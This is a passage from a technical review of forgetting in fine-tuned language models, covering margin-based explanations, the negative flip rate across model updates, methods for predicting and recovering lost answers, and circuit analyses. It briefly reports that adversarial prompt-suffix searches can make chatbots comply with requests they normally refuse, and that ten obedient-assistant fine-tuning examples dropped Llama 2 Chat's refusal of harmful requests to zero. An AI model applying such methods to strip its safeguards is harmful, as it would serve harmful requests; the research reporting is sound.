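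In a second experiment, they made up places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. The researchers then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing parts of the realistic ones with pieces of code. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the falls were:

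| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the original model | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the same margin condition that applies to compression. The model knows that Milan is in Italy as long as Italy has the highest score. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the model represents the two places similarly. It forgets the fact about Milan when Greece overtakes Italy. For a fact with margin m before fine-tuning, they derive:

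chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / [η × √(S/d)])

Here η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation. S is the sum of the squared similarities between the old fact's subject and each new fact's subject. The function g falls as the value in brackets rises, so a wide margin protects a fact, while a high learning rate or many similar new facts put it at risk. Four times as many new facts of equal similarity would make S four times as large, and an old fact would need twice the margin for the same protection.

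The formula comes from a simplified model of memory, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not exact amounts. Their experiments with invented places varied the number and similarity of the new facts, so the results are good evidence for the denominator but don't directly test the role of the margin. If the formula is right, near-ties are still the easiest answers to lose, but enough similar new facts can also overturn an answer with a large margin.

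### Updates and the negative flip rate

In software engineering, a regression is a fault that an update introduces. Yan and colleagues measured regressions in image classifiers with the negative flip rate, the share of test images that the old version classifies correctly and the new version gets wrong. In this work, the new version is often a network trained separately from the old one, in which case forgetting does not explain the lost answers.

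Yan and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images. Even updating from AlexNet, a much older network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 introduced new errors on 3%.

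Such losses were reduced by training the new network partly to reproduce the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. In a test with a smaller network, this method lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% under ordinary retraining to 2.4%, with almost the same overall error rate. Ordinary training with extra weight on those images lowered the rate only to 5.7%. Averaging the outputs of several networks lowered it to 1.7% but required about 16 times as many parameters.

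Yuqing Xie and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate to language tasks in 2021. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), they defined the goal of an update as training the best new model whose negative flip rate is zero or below a chosen value. In practice, they replaced this strict limit with an extra training objective that kept the new model's outputs close to the old one's.

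*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that updating an image classifier with new categories reduces the margins between categories. Its training method tries to preserve those margins.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied a common problem for companies that build on someone else's language model. A company trains a small adapter for its own task and has to train a new one when the underlying model changes. The researchers trained adapters for the old and new models with the same procedure, then trained the new adapter further with their own method, also called MUSCLE. When the new adapter predicted the correct next word in a training example, they trained it to match the new model's probabilities. Otherwise, they trained it to match the old model's.

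The table gives results for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, PIQA and GSM8K. Lost answers are percentages of all questions.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Lost | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Lost with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% | 79.3% | 7.6% |
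| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% |

The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 left accuracy on these tests almost unchanged, but more than a tenth of the answers went from right to wrong. In the last row, the 2.0% lost is 59% of the few answers that Phi 1 had right.

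MUSCLE reduced the losses on HellaSwag by 41% for Llama, but the model also made fewer errors overall. As a share of the losses that unrelated errors would cause, the losses fell from 52% to 41%, or by about a fifth. The ordinary new adapter wasn't trained for as long, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. MUSCLE worked least well when the old model was much weaker than the new one, and in the last row it reduced accuracy without noticeably reducing the losses. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that imitating such a weak model may not be worthwhile.

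### Predicting which answers a model will lose

If near-ties are most likely to flip, a developer might be able to predict losses from the old model's confidence. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this with greedy decoding on five updates of models with 7B to 9B parameters, including Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. They treated a sixth update, the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately.

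Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of these scores over the five updates. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, GSM8K and MATH require written solutions, and HumanEval and MBPP require programs.

| Benchmark | Low confidence of old model | Low confidence of new model | New model, without knowing whether the old one was right |
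|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| MATH | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval | 0.44–0.64 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| MBPP | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

The old model's confidence predicts fairly well which multiple-choice answers will change, as expected from the margin explanation. It is a much weaker predictor for mathematics and programs, possibly because a written solution depends on hundreds of word choices, and a single near-tie between words can change the result even if the model is confident on average.

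The new model's confidence usually does better at identifying lost answers, but the task is easier when it includes only questions the old model got right. Every error the new model makes on those questions is a lost answer, so a signal only has to detect the new model's errors. A developer who doesn't know which old answers were right also has to distinguish lost answers from those that both versions got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence loses most of its value when it has to make this distinction.

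Sheng and Lu also compared the two versions directly, for example by measuring how much the probability the new model assigned to its own answer exceeded the probability the old model gave that answer. Such comparisons improved predictions most often for programs, and in three of the five updates for MATH, but no signal was best for every task or update. The HumanEval results are especially uncertain because there were only 10 to 17 lost answers per update.

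They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one update, this recovered 29.4% of the lost HumanEval answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other two cases they highlight, the old model failed questions the new one could answer, which largely cancelled the benefit. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer using the method on a new update might do worse.

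Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren tackled the problem using more information about the training. Their 2024 method uses associations between earlier examples and the ones a model is learning to forecast which earlier examples it will forget. A later version uses a table with a row for each new task and a column for each earlier example, in which a few shared patterns describe most of the forgetting. As Sheng and Lu point out, both methods need statistics from repeated, controlled fine-tuning runs. A company that receives a finished update doesn't have these statistics, so its difficulty in predicting losses doesn't contradict Jin and Ren's work. Repeated runs are likely to help because some examples are consistently easier to forget, as Toneva and colleagues found with pictures.

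Jin and Ren rank examples by risk, but a developer may want to know how likely a model is to retain a particular fact. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to calculate an upper limit on the chance of losing each of 64 protected facts. They changed a model's weights slightly at various points in a fine-tuning run and measured how each fact's margin responded. They then used these measurements to predict the effects of other small changes, and the predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998.

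Predicting actual forgetting was much harder. Five predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact required a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had used to check their method. They then excluded facts whose sensitivity changed too much during training. This more cautious method put the chance of forgetting below 5% for only 24% of the facts that had survived a first run, but the models forgot none of these in 34,256 checks.

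The runs lasted only 40 or 80 training steps and used a simpler training algorithm than most developers use. For a 40-step run, the measurements took about as much computation as doing the fine-tuning 38 times, so a developer who plans to fine-tune a model only once would do better to run the training and test the result.

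## Whether the lost answers are gone or only not produced

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge behind the right one. Psychologists have long distinguished between what a person has stored and what the person can recall at a given moment, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. To look for stored knowledge that a model no longer produces, researchers change the prompt, retrain the model briefly or examine the numbers inside the network. These tests can give conflicting results for the same model.

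### Changing the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that a fine-tuned model may misidentify the task a prompt calls for. As Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) summarize the idea in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, a model first infers the task and then applies the matching ability, and fine-tuning biases the first step towards the new task. On this account, the old ability survives, but the old prompt no longer triggers it. Sun and colleagues think the evidence came only from synthetic data and small networks, though Palit and colleagues also cite the work for results in which language models regained lost abilities when given a different prompt.

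Sun and colleagues report an example of such an error after training Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models on 15 classification tasks in sequence, with an explanation before each answer. One later task was sorting Yahoo questions by topic. When a model then had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, it answered "Health and Wellness", as if it were still choosing a topic.

In the first experiment, the models received the beginning of a correct explanation. Llama 2 13B needed the first 40% of the explanation to return steadily to its earlier accuracy on two tests of this kind, and Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. GPT-4o classified the first fifth of an explanation as giving away the answer in about 5% of cases, and the first half in 47%. Much of the recovery may therefore have come from hints in the explanations, although the 7B and 13B models partly recovered with only the first fifth.

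Their second experiment tested lost answers individually. For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before it learned the later tasks and incorrectly afterwards. A search program then looked for a meaningless string of text to add to each prompt, keeping changes that made the model more likely to produce either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation. With these strings, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly again.

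This is weaker evidence than it looks. For every question, the program searched for a separate string that would push the model towards a correct response. Other researchers developed the same technique to make chatbots comply with requests they normally refuse, so it can change a model's responses a great deal. Sun and colleagues didn't run the search on questions the model had never answered correctly. If the search had also produced correct answers to 90% of those, the result would not be evidence that knowledge had survived.

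The added strings restored answers without bringing back the reasoning that used to lead to them. The explanations that came with the restored answers barely resembled the original ones. On one test, which scored word overlap with the originals from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned model's explanations scored 0.28 without the strings and 0.29 with them. A paraphrase of the originals scored 0.66.

### Retraining on other questions

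A recovery test is more convincing when the treatment can't supply the answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed such a test with 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other details. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 of them, fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

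Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps. To check whether the facts had survived, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so a model without the facts would score close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%.

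The model began with almost all the answers right, so this overall score also indicates how many individual answers it lost and recovered. It got about 80% of them wrong by the end of training, but only about 4% wrong after the retraining. So about 19 in 20 of the lost answers came back.

Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier fine-tuning on the old questions had, which they interpret as undoing that fine-tuning. Later steps changed the weights in different directions, especially in the lowest layers. (A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and the lowest are closest to the input.)

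They propose freezing the lowest layers, which keeps those weights unchanged while the model learns the new task. Freezing raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised accuracy on the old questions to 77%. Freezing requires no old data, but the model still couldn't produce more than half of the surviving facts when asked an ordinary question.

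Freezing layers can also interfere with new learning. When the researchers edited facts in a Llama 3 model, freezing three layers from the start lowered the success rate from 62% to 54%. But freezing one layer after the first batch of edits raised it to 71%.

They found a similar collapse in safety training. Ten examples that taught Llama 2 7B Chat to act as a completely obedient assistant reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. This is less informative than the biography experiment, because refusing is simple enough that a model with no earlier safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

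In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues looked for the point at which retraining no longer fully restores a model's scores. They trained Llama 2 models to follow instructions for ten passes over the data. At various points they retrained a copy on about 40,000 web passages, chosen to resemble text the model had probably already seen. Copies taken early in the instruction training then matched or exceeded the original model's scores on MMLU and another knowledge test. Copies taken later improved but still scored below the original model.

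The late shortfall suggests that some knowledge was gone, since after retraining the copies predicted ordinary web text as well as the original model did. But the differences were only a few percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues report only whole-benchmark scores, which don't show whether a copy regained the answers it had lost.

### Facts that come back by themselves

Palit and colleagues produced a collapse that partly reversed without any old examples. They also used invented people, but for each kind of question, such as a person's home town, they split the possible answers into two groups. Half of the original people had answers from the first group and half from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group.

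Recall of the first half's facts quickly fell to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined again. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in its group for 86% of these facts. Most of the wrong answers came from the other group.

The researchers explain this by splitting the change in a fact's answer scores into two parts:

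change in scores = change shared by all old facts + change specific to this fact

Suppose the correct answer, Boston, has a score of 5, the next-best answer in its group has 2, and the best answer in the other group has 3. If learning about the new people adds 3 points to every answer in the other group, the best answer there beats Boston 6 to 5. Boston still leads its own group, so removing the shared change would make it win again. When the researchers subtracted the shared change from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

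The shared change arises because the model represents the questions similarly, so training on new ones moves the representations of old ones in the same direction. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large shared part leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared part makes it less accurate on them too. Further training then reduces the shared part, and the model can recall many of the old facts again.

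The same team tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on 422 facts it already knew. When they taught it facts about invented people, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When they taught it which companies made various real products, recall never recovered. They think the shared change stayed useful in the second case because a product's type is a clue to its maker (a car probably comes from a carmaker), but they acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways.

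They then removed the largest direction of change from each table of weights that fine-tuning had changed. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit is much better evidence than the strings that Sun and colleagues added to prompts, because it was the same for every question and used none of the correct answers. It also made the model worse at the new facts, so it partly reversed the fine-tuning. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, an edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited one that was equally accurate on the new facts.

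In a simplified network with 128 old facts, replaying 16 of them raised the lowest accuracy reached on the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Replay counteracted the change shared by all the facts but did little about the slow damage to individual ones.

Retraining on unrelated material can bring back knowledge that researchers have tried to remove. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports this for networks trained on logical formulas. The retraining moved the weights almost directly back along the path of the erasure, so the erasure had left something that retraining could recover.

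### Rules that a model understands but no longer uses

A model can stop producing something and still understand it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* shows this with an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 symbols. The main experiment used 24 possible symbols at each level, and each could become any of six pairs. If A can become BC or DE, those pairs are synonyms because both stand for A. No pair stands for more than one symbol, so every sequence has only one possible structure.

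The researchers trained a model on this grammar, then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining rules, so it had nothing new to learn. Its use of the deleted rules fell quickly from half of all cases to almost none.

To test whether it still recognised the deleted rules, the researchers took a sequence x and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, giving a changed sequence Rx. They compared the model's internal representations h of the two:

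q = average of [h(x) · h(Rx)] / d

Here d is the number of values in each representation, and the researchers standardized the values first. A q of 1 means the model represents the two versions identically. q stayed close to 1 after the model stopped producing deleted rules, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

A probe like this may find information that a model cannot use, so the researchers also had the model predict a symbol from a context written using deleted rules. It did this nearly as well as possible until about when q began to fall, so until then it was still using the information to interpret what it read.

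However, changing the prompt didn't make the model use the deleted rules again. When the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model usually identified the sequence's meaning and continued it correctly, but almost always with the rules that fine-tuning had kept. Someone who relied on this prompt alone would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the deleted rules.

In one run, the researchers also retrained copies of the model on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of cases, close to the normal 50%. Copies taken before the representations decayed relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. But relearning took longer the more fine-tuning a copy had been through, even while its representations were still intact. The simplest rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first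 had to undo the model's strong bias against them. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the underlying knowledge.

The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate, η. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, t updates move it by about η × t. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel and move it by about η × √t. The time needed to reach a given distance is then:

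consistent updates: t ∝ 1/η

random updates: t ∝ 1/η²

The loss of the old behaviour followed the first pattern, and the decay of the representations followed the second. By this rule, a learning rate ten times lower would delay the loss of behaviour by a factor of 10 and the decay of the representations by a factor of 100. The researchers tested rates about three times higher and lower than their usual one, and the results fitted the rule well.

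They also pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. A copy from step 100 relearned French almost immediately, while copies from step 1,000 onwards took nearly as long as a model trained only on English.

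The gap between the two kinds of forgetting was much shorter here than in the grammar, so fine-tuning can do lasting damage fairly soon. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate one-twelfth as high, which may partly explain why their model still had 96% of its facts after 62,500 steps. In larger code-writing models fine-tuned to use one formatting style, a similar gap appeared only in some cases.

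### Changes in the network's circuits

Other researchers have looked for damage in a model's circuits, the parts of the network it uses for a task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and examined its attention heads, components that pass information between words. They replaced the activity of some heads with activity from a different question to look for a small set of heads that could change the answer.

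The original model's circuit contained 297 of about 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of those heads, and the RL model's included 68%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that this greater overlap may explain why RL causes less forgetting. The RL model moved further from the original by KL divergence than the SFT model did, contrary to the explanation in *RL's Razor*.

The overlap is hard to interpret because each circuit contains about half of all the heads, so even unrelated circuits would overlap a lot. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads, and a random set of that size would include 46% of the original circuit on average. For the RL model, the figure would be 51%. The overlap is still higher for RL after allowing for chance, but for SFT it is only six percentage points above chance. The paper doesn't report how much two searches of the same unchanged model agree, which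 would help in interpreting these results.

The experiment has two larger problems. The circuits were for science questions, the task the models were learning, so changes in them don't show damage to earlier abilities. The researchers also produced the RL model by training the SFT model further, so the experiment doesn't compare two ways of training the same original model. They give no scores for the earlier abilities and did not try to recover any lost ones. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether the knowledge behind lost answers survives.

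### When to call knowledge lost

Whether an answer counts as lost depends partly on who needs it. For someone who types an ordinary question, the answer is lost if the model no longer gives it. A developer may care more about whether an hour of retraining would bring it back. A probe tests only whether the information is still in the network, and a successful probe doesn't by itself make the information available to anyone.

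Successful recovery proves more when the same treatment fails on knowledge that was never there. The experiments differ a great deal in this respect:

| Study | What the researchers scored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 100 lost answers per task | No questions the model had never answered correctly |
| Zheng and colleagues | A whole task, with nearly all answers right at first | Copies from earlier in pretraining |
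| Zhang and colleagues | Whole benchmarks | The original model only |
| Palit and colleagues, OLMo 2 | Facts the model already knew | Removal of a random direction |
| *Two Timescales*, relearning | Use of whole sets of rules or a whole language | New networks and, for French, an English-only model |

Failed recovery is harder to interpret, because another prompt or more retraining might have worked. Researchers can show that a particular method no longer recovers the knowledge, or that relearning takes as long as learning from scratch, but they can't rule out every other method.

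The recovery rates of 90% or more also come mainly from cases in which fine-tuning disrupted a whole task at once. One correction can then bring back thousands of answers, because they were lost for the same reason. These rates are a poor guide to the scattered losses behind a stable average, which may have different causes. S1.1-3B lost 51 MATH-500 answers but gained 50, so it could clearly still do mathematics. Some of its lost answers may have been near-ties, and others may reflect slow damage to particular abilities, a kind of damage that the correction for OLMo 2 did not repair.

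None of these experiments tested such scattered losses with an adequate comparison. An evaluator could retrain the model briefly on other problems, then count how many more of the 51 it solves than in a rerun without retraining. The 125 problems that neither version solved are probably harder, so they would be an imperfect comparison. It would be better to use problems similar in difficulty to the 51 that the original model had also failed on.
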